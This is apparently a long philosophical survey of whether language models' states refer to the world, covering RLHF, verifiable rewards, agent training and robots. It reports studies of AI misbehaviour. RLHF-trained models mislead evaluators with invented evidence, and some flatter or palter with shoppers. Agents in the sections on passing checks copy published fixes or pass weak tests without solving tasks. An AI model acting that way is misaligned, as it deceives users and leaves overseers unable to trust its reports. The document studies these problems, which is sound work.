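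*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* gives a reason to accept the claim about pre-training, which resembles Butlin's view of GPT-3. We can call it an error when a model writes that the earth is flat, but we could say the same of a false sentence in Wikipedia, which misrepresents the earth only through its readers. The model's own standard is prediction, so it makes no mistake when it correctly continues a flat-earther's text. Coelho Mollo and Millière would reply with the example of Othello-GPT, which predicts moves by tracking the board.

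If fine-tuning gives a model's states the function of tracking its judges' beliefs, that function would be world-involving, because beliefs exist outside language and a judge can hold one without ever writing it down. The states would then be about something other than text, but they would be about people rather than cities. An anthropologist's record of what villagers believe about spirits can be accurate even though there are no spirits. If the model's states about Canberra work in the same way, they connect the model to its judges, and would do so even if Canberra didn't exist.

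The critic's reasoning could also make the model's states about judges' recorded choices instead of their beliefs, because a judge's belief affects the model only through the choice the judge records. As with the frog, every link in the causal chain is a candidate for what the states are about. A critic who stops at beliefs needs a reason, and that reason might also justify saying that the states are about the facts.

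What counts as an error depends on whether a chatbot's states represent the facts or its judges' beliefs. Suppose the chatbot repeats a misconception that all its judges share. That is a misrepresentation if its states represent the facts, but an accurate representation if they represent the judges' beliefs.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can understand matters concerning the world without its states being directed at the world. A chatbot might therefore understand medicine even if its states represented only what people believe about medicine. Coelho Mollo and Millière also separate understanding from reference, but they argue that models' states do refer to the world, and they don't claim that the models understand it. The two sides could agree about everything a medical chatbot can do and still disagree about what its words refer to. Their disagreement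 would matter most to someone who wanted the chatbot to notice where doctors are wrong.

### A link to the world borrowed from raters

Cojocariu argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023) that teleosemantics works for animals because the animal whose visual states acquire content also depends on those states to survive. A frog that snaps at shadows, for example, goes hungry. Chatbots don't meet this condition. In preference tuning, training selects the model's states, but only the rater has dealt with the world, and the model receives just a number that makes similar text more or less likely. Cojocariu concludes that the model's only connection to the world is borrowed from raters.

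However, a reward can depend on someone's judgement without being a reward for tracking what that person thinks. A trainer who gives a dog a treat for stopping at kerbs has to see each kerb and will occasionally make a mistake, but the dog still learns about kerbs. The dog can see the kerb for itself, whereas a text-only chatbot receives both its information and its rewards through people. If the people who wrote its training text and the people who judge its answers make the same mistake, nothing in the training will tend to correct it.

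Cojocariu illustrates the missing connection with imagined settlers who take a chatbot from Earth to Mars. Gravity there is 0.38 times as strong as on Earth, so the settlers start to use "heavy" and "light" differently, and "outside" comes to mean a lethal near-vacuum. The chatbot keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers wrote. Cojocariu takes this as a sign that the chatbot's states track text about a world rather than the world itself.

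But being out of date is a way of being wrong about the world. Someone who slept through the journey and woke up believing they were still on Earth might give the same advice, and would have a false belief about the air outside. On a theory that bases content on past selection, the chatbot's states could likewise be about fresh air and be wrong on Mars. The sleeper would soon discover the mistake by looking out of a window, but the chatbot has no way to discover it.

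Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls an output answerable to something if a mismatch between them can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. A text-trained model can inherit some answerability from corrections that people made in the past, which Reynolds calls derivative answerability. Live answerability requires a route by which new mismatches can reach the system, such as a sensor, an up-to-date record or a test result. Reynolds doesn't deny that a model without such a route can refer to things, but argues that reference alone wouldn't let it detect and repair new errors.

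In Reynolds's example, a laboratory instrument and a language model both produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", with the same truth conditions. But technicians can check the instrument against standard samples, whereas the model may have produced the number because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports. By the same reasoning, giving the chatbot on Mars an air-pressure sensor would help more than giving it a new meaning for "outside".

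Reynolds expects each kind of assistance to help mainly with the tasks that need it. For example, looking up records should help when a model lacks access to them, and checking answers against each other should help when the answers are inconsistent. Feedback from human preferences should make responses suit the conversation better before it makes them more answerable to the facts. Earlier experiments on RLHF fit this prediction but do not test it, because Reynolds made it after they appeared.

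### Judges who become easier to convince

Flattery is the best-known way for a model to win approval without being accurate. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the facts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites Sharma and colleagues (2023) for evidence that people sometimes approve of flawed responses because they are sycophantic, and that training a model to be helpful can make it more sycophantic. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its widely used GPT-4o model days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering.

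To test whether a model could mislead people, Sharma and colleagues explicitly told it to deceive them. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF could make a model misleading without that instruction. They first trained a model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers, only one of which was correct, and arguing for its choice. They then trained it further with one of two reward models. One had learned from people's evaluations of answers to this kind of question, and the other from the general preferences of users of ChatbotArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' responses.

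In a second experiment, another model wrote computer programs. The researchers had noticed that people usually check a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests. In both experiments, human evaluators then judged answers that the model had given to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which answers were which. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten minutes for each program.

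| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, evaluations of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after the training, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. On the reading task, the evaluators had a financial reason to be accurate rather than kind, since they earned $3 for a correct judgement and only $1.50 for an incorrect one. They also put no less effort into judging the answers given after RLHF, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

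The evaluators' comments suggest why they were misled. When the original model defended a wrong answer, it might start by arguing for one choice and end by arguing for the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case, the RLHF model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing.

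The judges in the example with 100 questions had fixed beliefs, and the model could only match them. In this experiment, the model's arguments helped determine what the judges believed. A state that helps a model write such arguments doesn't have to carry information about what a judge already thinks, and may only need to carry information about what people find convincing.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct, and had people evaluate their answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and the evaluators' tendency to accept wrong answers rose much less than under the other rewards. This suggests that the problem came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. But the correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so both rewards depended on human judgement, and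 the better one depended on people who had checked more carefully.

### What a model believes and what it claims

Wen and colleagues measured what models wrote and what people thought of it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, also tried to measure what models believed. Their title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for its truth. They tested models in a simulated shop, where a user wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The assistant had a table of product features, which might show that the cheapest product had the feature, show that it didn't, or leave this out.

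The researchers compared models before and after RLHF that aimed at immediate user satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed that the product had the feature, before RLHF | Claimed this after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The association between the table and the assistant's claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). One would expect this if approval is the target. A user who can see only the price has little basis for rating a true claim above a false one, so a reassuring answer gets a good rating whether or not it is true.

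To estimate the model's belief, Liang and colleagues asked it separately, as a multiple-choice question, whether a statement was true. They took the probability that it gave to "true" as its belief, *p*. They then compared these beliefs with its explicit claims, *y*, which were 1 if it claimed that the statement was true and 0 if it claimed that it was false. Their index of indifference to truth is

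1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that only the first two are true, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims that only the first and last are true, r is 0 and the index is 1. A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes also has an index near 0, because a consistent liar is not indifferent to the truth.

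RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues concluded that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. If they are right, training for approval changed how the model's claims related to its beliefs more than it changed the beliefs. Bottman and Oblomkov similarly found that a probe could still detect the truth inside models that had learned to bluff.

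The measure of belief has a weakness, because a multiple-choice answer is also an output. Training on conversations with shoppers might not change a model's answers to test questions, in which case the difference would be between two kinds of output rather than between what the model believes and what it claims. Wen and colleagues looked inside their models, using a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On their own RLHF models, the method detected wrong answers little better than chance.

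The two results are compatible. In the simulated shop, the assistant only had to read a table to know whether a product had a feature. Wen and colleagues' models had to work out the answer to a difficult question. When they were wrong, they may have had no internal state that represented the right answer, or they may have had one that the method missed.

### Whether judges reward truth often enough

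Defenders of the argument from post-training can accept that judges make mistakes, because Millikan's theory only requires a signal to have been right often enough. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers it a live empirical possibility that text-based models represent things in the world, even though many of these models have no direct contact with those things. Feedback might help make this possible, because judges usually reject "Sydney" for being false rather than badly written.

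The example with 100 questions shows why this reply is incomplete. The facts explain the points that a model earns on 80 questions, but the judges' beliefs explain the points on all 100. The defender needs a reason to look past the beliefs to the facts behind them. One reason is that the facts explain why the judges are right about those 80 questions. For example, they believe that Canberra is the capital because it is. So the facts help explain the points, but the beliefs still explain them too.

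A better reason is that judges often have no opinion in advance. Suppose a judge staying in a mountain hut asks how long to boil an egg, then tries the answer and rewards it if the egg is properly cooked. The model has no existing opinion to match. It could try to predict the opinion the judge will form, but that will depend on how the egg turns out. The most reliable way to earn the reward is therefore to base the answer on how eggs cook at that altitude.

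How far human feedback connects a model to the world therefore depends on how the judges form their opinions. The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment had little time to check the answers, and the shoppers in the other experiment could see only the price. These experiments are good evidence that feedback can favour approval over truth when people can't check what they're told, but they are weak evidence about feedback from people who are able to check.

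### Learning from other people's word

Grindrod gives another reply, that people also learn about much of the world through other people's language. For example, many schoolchildren have learned that only the tip of the tongue can taste sweetness. This is false, but pupils earned marks for saying it. We would ordinarily say that these pupils had a false belief about tongues, rather than a true one about which answer their teachers expected.

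The comparison shows that a learner's beliefs can still be about the world when the people they learn from share a mistake. But the pupil has other connections to tongues, since they have one and could discover the mistake by putting sugar on the back of it. Cojocariu would add that a child has some experience of things such as tongues and cats before learning the words for them. A chatbot's words may lack this background.

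The pupil may also care about more than the mark. A pupil who wants to know about tongues will treat the teacher's approval as evidence, as de Font-Reaulx suggests people treat reward. Another pupil might only want to please examiners, and would give a different answer to a different examiner. That pupil could still have beliefs about tongues, but those beliefs would no longer explain their answers. Whether a chatbot is more like the first pupil or the second is partly an empirical question.

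### What a good flatterer needs to know

A system that seeks approval may still have to represent the facts. Liang and colleagues studied paltering, which is misleading someone with literally true statements. In their example, an assistant recommends an investment fund by pointing to its strong past returns, without mentioning its high risks. To do this reliably, an assistant would need information about the risks, so that it can avoid mentioning them, and about what a customer is likely to infer from the returns.

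Paltering, or using true statements to mislead, became more common after RLHF. It also harmed users' decisions more, with its estimated effect on decision quality going from −0.49 to −0.89 on the study's scale. If the model was choosing true statements for their misleading effect, its success depended on information about both the product and the customer. Training for approval would then have given some of the model's states the function of tracking facts, even though the model used them to mislead.

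But simple flattery requires much less. An assistant in the simulated shop could please most users by claiming that every product had the feature they wanted, without using any information about the products. Llama-3-8b moved only partway towards this strategy. After RLHF, it still denied that the product had the feature in 25.8% of cases where its table showed that the feature was missing, compared with 1.2% where the feature was present. So information about the product still affected its claims. But RLHF had weakened this effect, so the reward for satisfaction probably did not select the states responsible for it.

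In the example with 100 questions, a model could earn full approval by learning what the judges like to hear on each subject. It could also do so by keeping track of the facts and learning where the judges depart from them, which happens on 30 questions if we include flattery. Both methods produce the same answers for these judges, but they would lead to different behaviour if new judges had different misconceptions. A model using the second method could keep its information about the facts and learn only the new exceptions.

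### An experiment that could separate the hypotheses

Researchers could test these possibilities by controlling both the facts and the judges' mistakes. An invented town would serve the purpose, because no model could have read about it before:

1. Train a model on texts about the town, some by well-informed writers and others by writers who share certain misconceptions.
2. Make four copies of the model and train each with a different reward: for true answers, for answers that the judges believe, for answers that they like, or at random.
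3. Use probes to look in each copy for states that carry information about the facts, the judges' beliefs and their approval, using questions on which the three differ.
4. Change each of these states and see which answers change.
5. Replace the judges with others who have different misconceptions, continue the training, and repeat the measurements.

If the copy trained on approval learned to track the facts and adjust for the judges, disrupting its state for the facts should spoil many answers that the judges liked, and this state should persist when new judges are brought in. If it instead learned a single state that tracks approval, disrupting the state for the facts should have little effect, and the state for approval should change with the judges. The copy with random rewards would show which of these states persist regardless of what the model is rewarded for.

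Wen and colleagues carried out part of this experiment by comparing a reward for correctness with rewards based on people's preferences. They did not follow particular states through training and test what those states do. The full experiment would also need judges who are wrong during training, not only in the final test, as the example with 100 questions shows.

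## Agents rewarded by tests, tools and environments

A persuasive but false explanation of a program doesn't affect whether the program passes its tests. Many developers therefore use verifiable rewards where an automatic check is possible. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described in *DeepSeek-R1* how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way. The company started from a pre-trained model and skipped the usual stage of training on examples of good responses. R1-Zero worked on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A program compared the model's mathematics answers with recorded answers and ran the model's code on prepared test cases. The model also earned some reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

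For these problems, Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models because they had found that language models learn to exploit them during long training.

### Sixteen attempts at one problem

R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each problem. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each response a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

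The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. The update makes every token in a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but six numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 47. Four of the 16 responses answer 47 and receive a reward of 1. The other twelve count the six numbers twice, answer 53 and receive 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58.

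| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A success changes the model more when it is rare. If all 16 responses succeed or all 16 fail, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded these steps separately. The update gives every part of a response the same credit, so it also reinforces any mistakes on the way to a correct answer. The experiments with random rewards showed that a higher score doesn't prove that training selected states because they tracked the right answers.

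In the mathematics problem, the model succeeds by writing the same number as the recorded answer, so it would be rewarded for a wrong answer if the record were wrong. In a programming problem, the computer runs the model's code, and the reward depends on what the code does rather than on whether its text matches a recorded answer.

Some tasks have no such check. Guo and colleagues named writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build. To train the finished model, R1, on general requests, DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model to exploit them.

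### Agents that work over many steps

R1 could not use tools, but a newer agent can issue a command, read the result and decide what to do next, perhaps hundreds of times. The command might run a program, search documents or click a button on a screen. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes in detail how developers train such agents. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and attempts averaged more than 100,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning for the larger of two models cost $2.6 million.

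About two thirds of the tasks involved programming, typically repairing a fault in an existing program. The tests for the fault had to fail before the repair and pass after it, while all other tests had to keep passing. For office work, Xiaomi built local imitations of business software, with files and databases that it could reset for each attempt. After each attempt, code checked things like the values in a database and whether the agent had changed unrelated files. Language models graded the more open-ended parts. In cybersecurity tasks, the agent had to make a program crash, and a check compared the type and location of the crash with those of a known fault.

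Xiaomi also compared each attempt with others at the same task, and discarded groups in which all attempts passed or all failed. The agent read the results of its commands, but the updates applied only to the text it had written.

On a test of long programming tasks, the larger model's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during reinforcement learning. In October 2026, Xiaomi compared the finished model with three American ones on other tests:

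| Score out of 100 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using web and desktop applications | 82.0 | 83.4 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| Coordinating work across business applications | 53.1 | 50.3 | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Complex tasks using text commands | 34.9 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 42.4 |

### The case for rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. David Silver worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They object to human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to. For example, an expert might rate a cake recipe by reading it, when someone could bake the cake, eat it and report how it tasted. They call rewards based on such consequences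 "grounded". The term describes where a reward comes from, not what a system's words refer to, but the two are connected if rewards select the internal states that produce those words.

A person can provide a grounded reward if they have experienced the result. Other sources include heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, and carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on climate change.

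Silver and Sutton's main argument is that an agent can't learn a strategy that experts undervalue if those experts reward only what they already recognise as good. An agent trained on expert answers 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's physics. People moved beyond these ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think that an agent unable to do so would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Their example of an agent that can test its ideas is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

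But a reward can come from the environment and still depend on approval. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes "likes", which people can give to a false story as easily as to a true one. They also suggest that a network could turn a user's goal, such as getting fitter, into a combination of measurements, which could then be adjusted according to the user's satisfaction. A user who enjoys flattering progress reports might make the combination worse. It helps that the user has a chance to find out what happened, as the judge with the boiled egg did.

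*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, accepts that AI systems need signals from real outcomes, but objects that people also learn a great deal from one another through language. For example, a low sleep score might show a health assistant that its advice failed, and the user could tell it why.

### Sutton's objections to language models

Sutton has since been more critical of language models. Sutton predicted in a talk that people would come to see them as a "momentary fixation of the world", as the National University of Singapore reported in *Experience beats knowledge* in June 2025. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, published that September, Sutton said these models mimic people and can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. Sutton also argued that they have no goal, so nothing makes one response right and another wrong.

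Patel replied that imitation is a useful starting point because it lets a model get some answers right, which rewards can then reinforce. In GRPO, for example, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. Patel also pointed to models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model could have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics differs from the physical world, where an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions.

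Agents like Xiaomi's meet part of this objection, because they have tasks they can fail and their commands have consequences. However, Xiaomi's updates did not train the agent to predict the results of its commands, which is the kind of prediction Sutton thinks is missing. Training could still favour such predictions indirectly, because an agent that knows what a command will do wastes fewer steps and makes fewer mistakes.

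In 2026, Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, founded a company called Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models an amazing breakthrough in the use of language, but said that using language is only about a quarter of intelligence. The main complaint was that the models' parameters do not change after release. When the interviewers mentioned that Cursor updates its code-completion model from use, Javed agreed that this was continual learning, but called it inefficient because it pools data from many users and can't teach one user's copy something specific.

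The interviewers also noted that some companies train self-driving cars mostly in simulations. Javed replied that engineers have to notice where a simulation differs from the world and correct it, whereas an agent that learned its own simulation could correct it from experience.

### A state for "this file exists"

Suppose an agent has to add a line to a settings file, or create the file if there isn't one. It lists the folder's contents and reads the result. Some of its internal state then depends on whether the file is there, and that state affects the agent's next command. At the end, a program checks that the file contains the new line and any lines it had before.

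Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions are plausibly met here. The state carries information about the file, and attempts pass more often when the state matches the disk, so training would tend to select it for carrying that information. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's belief about the file. If the engineer who set the task had forgotten that the folder contained a settings file, the agent would still fail by overwriting it.

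The engineer still decides what counts as success, but whether the agent has succeeded depends on the state of the disk. When a judge rewards the answer "Canberra", the judge's opinion both defines success and determines whether the answer achieves it.

A sceptic can reply that the agent reads about the file only in text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* treats this confinement to text as the main challenge for the view that language models represent real things. On this objection, the agent's state might be about the folder listing, not the file. But the two can come apart. Suppose the agent attempts 100 tasks, and in ten of them a script that it runs later deletes the file:

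| What the agent's state tracks | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Whether the last listing named the file | 90 |
| Whether the file exists now | 100 |

Here a model gains points by tracking the facts, because the check examines the disk, whereas it lost points for doing so when judges shared misconceptions. If training never included such changes, both states would earn 100 points, so the reward would not favour either.

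It also helps if the same fact can reach the agent in different ways. Xiaomi trained its agents with several harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and passes it the results. The agents' average score on the long programming tasks rose from about 50% to 66% in three harnesses they had not trained with. An agent that relied on the exact wording of one harness's messages would probably not have improved so much. Dretske's idea about learning new ways to detect the same thing supports the same conclusion.

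Success semantics gives a similar result. If the agent believes that the file exists and acts on that belief by trying to add a line, it succeeds only if the file is there. The agent also needs permission to change the file and enough disk space, so the problem of the locked cupboard applies here too. But these conditions are all facts about the computer, not about anyone's opinion. It is less clear whether the agent wants the edited file or only a passed check.

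Both arguments concern what training would favour. To test whether an agent has such a state, researchers could look for it with a probe, switch it from "exists" to "doesn't exist", and see whether the agent tries to create a file that is already there.

### From files to dogs and grief

Files are a favourable case because training can include real ones, of the same kind that the agent will deal with later, whereas a simulated ladder is not a real ladder. Training can also include real programs and real proofs that a computer can check.

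Other words in the same tasks have much less contact with what they stand for. A training database might contain a record of a complaint from an invented customer. The record is real, and the agent's reward may depend on finding it, but nobody made the complaint. An agent might also write booking software for a dog kennel. If someone replaced "dog" with a meaningless string in the instructions, the code and the tests, the same programs would pass. A test might require a plausible weight for a dog, but the test's author would have supplied the range. If the agent's word "dog" refers to dogs, the connection must come from other training.

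Rewards could connect an assistant's words to dogs if they depended on measurements of dogs. For example, an assistant that plans dogs' meals could be rewarded according to the dogs' weight on a vet's scales. Its errors about dogs would then lower its reward, even if every person involved shared them. The limit therefore depends on what the reward measures, not on whether the words are about something digital.

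Grief is harder because no instrument measures it directly. A bereaved person could say whether a letter of condolence had helped, and Silver and Sutton would count this as a grounded reward. But the person might say yes out of politeness, and the assistant might learn to write letters that people feel obliged to praise. The reward still depends on human judgement, though the judge is the grieving person, not an outside expert. Sutton similarly argued to Sequoia Capital that developers can't manufacture data about what is going on in other people's minds.

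### Results that inform and results that train

An agent can read the result of a command without learning from it in the sense that matters to a selection-based theory. A result can also shape a model that never reads it:

| System | Reads tool results while it works | Results of running code shaped its parameters |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | No | Yes |
| A chatbot given a search tool only after training | Yes | No |
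| Xiaomi's agents | Yes | Yes |

If the chatbot finds a report that Australia has moved its capital to Sydney, it can name Sydney when asked for the capital. In Reynolds's terms, the search makes it answerable to new facts. But the report does not give the word "capital" its reference, just as reading a thermometer doesn't teach someone what "temperature" means. If the chatbot's words referred only to other words before the search, they still would afterwards, because the report only adds more words.

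An agent that runs a test, sees it fail and changes its approach is an intermediate case. It gets feedback as it works, unlike a model that only answers a prompt, and patterns of activity that led to a passing test may persist for the rest of the task. If this counts as selection, it could give an internal state a temporary function. The parameters stay the same, so the function would not carry over to the next task unless the agent had kept notes.

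### Passing the check without doing the task

The argument from automatic checks depends on the agent passing them by doing the task. In one of Xiaomi's examples, the agent had to fix a bug in an old version of a widely used program, and the program's developers had already published a fix. The agent installed a newer version, looked for the fix there and could use it as an answer key. In other attempts, it downloaded the fixed code or searched online discussions for it.

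Xiaomi wanted to reward states that carry information about what was wrong with the program. An agent that copies the repair needs to know where to find it, and may need to know very little about the fault. Both kinds of information concern things outside language, so the agent's states could still be about the world. But its high score doesn't show that it has a state representing the cause of the fault.

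Although a copied repair works, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats such cheating as a special case of a wider problem, in which a solution passes the tests but is incorrect or doesn't genuinely solve the task. Suppose the tests for a sorting program use only two lists. A program that stores the sorted versions of both and prints the right one will pass, but it can't sort any other list. If training rewards many programs like this, a state that seems to mean "this program works" may have the function of tracking whether the program will pass its tests. Like the fake chocolate, a passed test then brings the reward without what the reward was for, which here is a working program.

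Agents from more than one company behave this way. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every leading model tested exploited flawed task specifications, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate.

Xiaomi tried to block shortcuts to the reward. It removed later versions of the code from the training environments, restricted network access and had another agent search for remaining leaks until it found none. An agent that can't copy the fix has to find the fault to earn the reward, so training is more likely to select states about the fault. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts during the final training.

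Another of Xiaomi's measures brought judgement back into the reward for many programming tasks. A language model examined the attempts and reduced the reward to zero if it confirmed that an agent had relied on a leaked or outside answer. It also ranked the successful repairs by qualities such as precision and craftsmanship. An agent could then earn more by copying in a way that the model missed, or by writing code that the model ranked higher for no good reason.

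## Robots that follow spoken and written instructions

A robot told to put a cup on a shelf has to move the cup, whereas a coding agent can copy a published fix. Physical tasks therefore seem to connect words to things especially firmly. The philosopher John Searle considered and rejected a version of this idea in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook in English while people outside pass in questions in Chinese, which Searle can't read. By matching the shapes of the characters to the rules, Searle passes back answers as good as a native speaker's but understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The "robot reply", which Searle attributed to researchers at Yale, is that the program doesn't understand because it has no body. A computer inside a robot could receive pictures from a camera and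 move arms and legs, so it could connect the Chinese word for "apple" with apples.

Searle answered that people who make this reply concede his main point, because they add something to symbol manipulation. He also imagined doing the computer's work himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he received would come from the camera, and some he sent out would move the legs, but he would not know this and would go on matching shapes.

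This answer shows at most that Searle wouldn't understand the characters. They might still refer to things, since reference doesn't require understanding. Suppose engineers revised the rulebook whenever the robot failed to pick up an apple. Eventually, the rules might use a certain character because it carries information about apples, even if the person following them didn't know it. On a selection-based theory, that character would represent apples. On the same theory, adding the body wouldn't do this if nobody revised the rulebook in response to what the robot did.

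### Harnad's thousand words

Harnad also thinks that words need a connection to perception and action, though not every word needs its own. In the Skywritings post *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad explains that "apple" is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle apples. People can learn most other words from definitions. Harnad and colleagues had found in a study of dictionaries that about 1,000 words would be enough to define all the rest. But those 1,000 can't get their meaning from definitions too, or the dictionary would be circular.

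A correspondent suggested to Harnad that language models have indirect grounding through other people's experience, much as blind people learn about colour from the sighted. Harnad replied that blind people connect what they hear to their own experience, which a text-only model lacks.

Harnad also skimmed the 2023 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, commented mainly on its abstract, and wrote that they "miss the point". He thinks the relation that matters is the capacity to recognise and manipulate what a word refers to, and that no chatbot has it. He wrote that a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it" if its abilities approached the full range of a person's.

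The two sides disagree partly because they ask different questions. Harnad asks whether a model's words mean anything to the model, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only whether they refer. But they also disagree about what connects a word to a thing. Harnad requires a capacity to recognise and act on the thing, while Coelho Mollo and Millière look to the system's history of learning. A robot programmed by hand to recognise and sort apples would have some of the capacity Harnad requires without having learned anything, whereas a chatbot tuned for accuracy would have a history of learning but lack that capacity.

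### SayCan: a language model that chooses what the robot does

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Ahn and colleagues at Google described SayCan, a system that used a language model called PaLM to direct a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot had 551 skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up an apple. PaLM had learned from text what people do in kitchens, but it had no information about what was in front of the robot.

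SayCan therefore gives each skill two scores. PaLM supplies the probability that the skill's description comes next in a written plan for the instruction. A second network, called a value function, estimates the probability that the robot could complete the skill from its present position, given what its camera shows. The value function learned by reinforcement, with a reward for completing a skill. SayCan multiplies the two:

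score = P(description | instruction and steps so far) × P(success | skill and current scene)

Suppose someone asks for an apple, and the robot can't see one yet. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the apple | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find an apple | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
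| Find a sponge | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

Using PaLM's probabilities alone, the robot would have tried to pick up an apple that wasn't there, but finding an apple has the highest product, so that step comes first. The program adds it to the written plan and scores every skill again. With an apple now in view, the value for picking it up might rise to 0.80 and PaLM's probability to 0.70, for a product of 0.56. The program repeats this process until "done" gets the highest score.

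Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a suitable sequence of skills 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value function, it chose a suitable sequence 67% of the time, so information about the scene helped.

Even so, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Google didn't change what PaLM's words refer to by connecting the model to a robot, because nobody trained PaLM on the robot's successes or failures. If the robot had dropped every apple it touched, PaLM's parameters would be the same, so the robot's record can't explain why PaLM has any of its states.

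The value function is a better candidate, since reward shaped its response to the words "pick up the apple". In SayCan, then, the language model has learned how a word is used in language, while the value function has learned from successful actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière later asked whether representational content in such a system belongs to the language model, a planning component, or the whole system over time. They suggested that different components might acquire content through different histories. Harnad's criterion seems to apply to the whole machine, which can find and pick up an apple on request, but its few hundred skills fall far short of a person's abilities.

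### General language models that drive a humanoid

Recent language models can do more of the work themselves. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) tested several of them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

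OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra made no mistakes when playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

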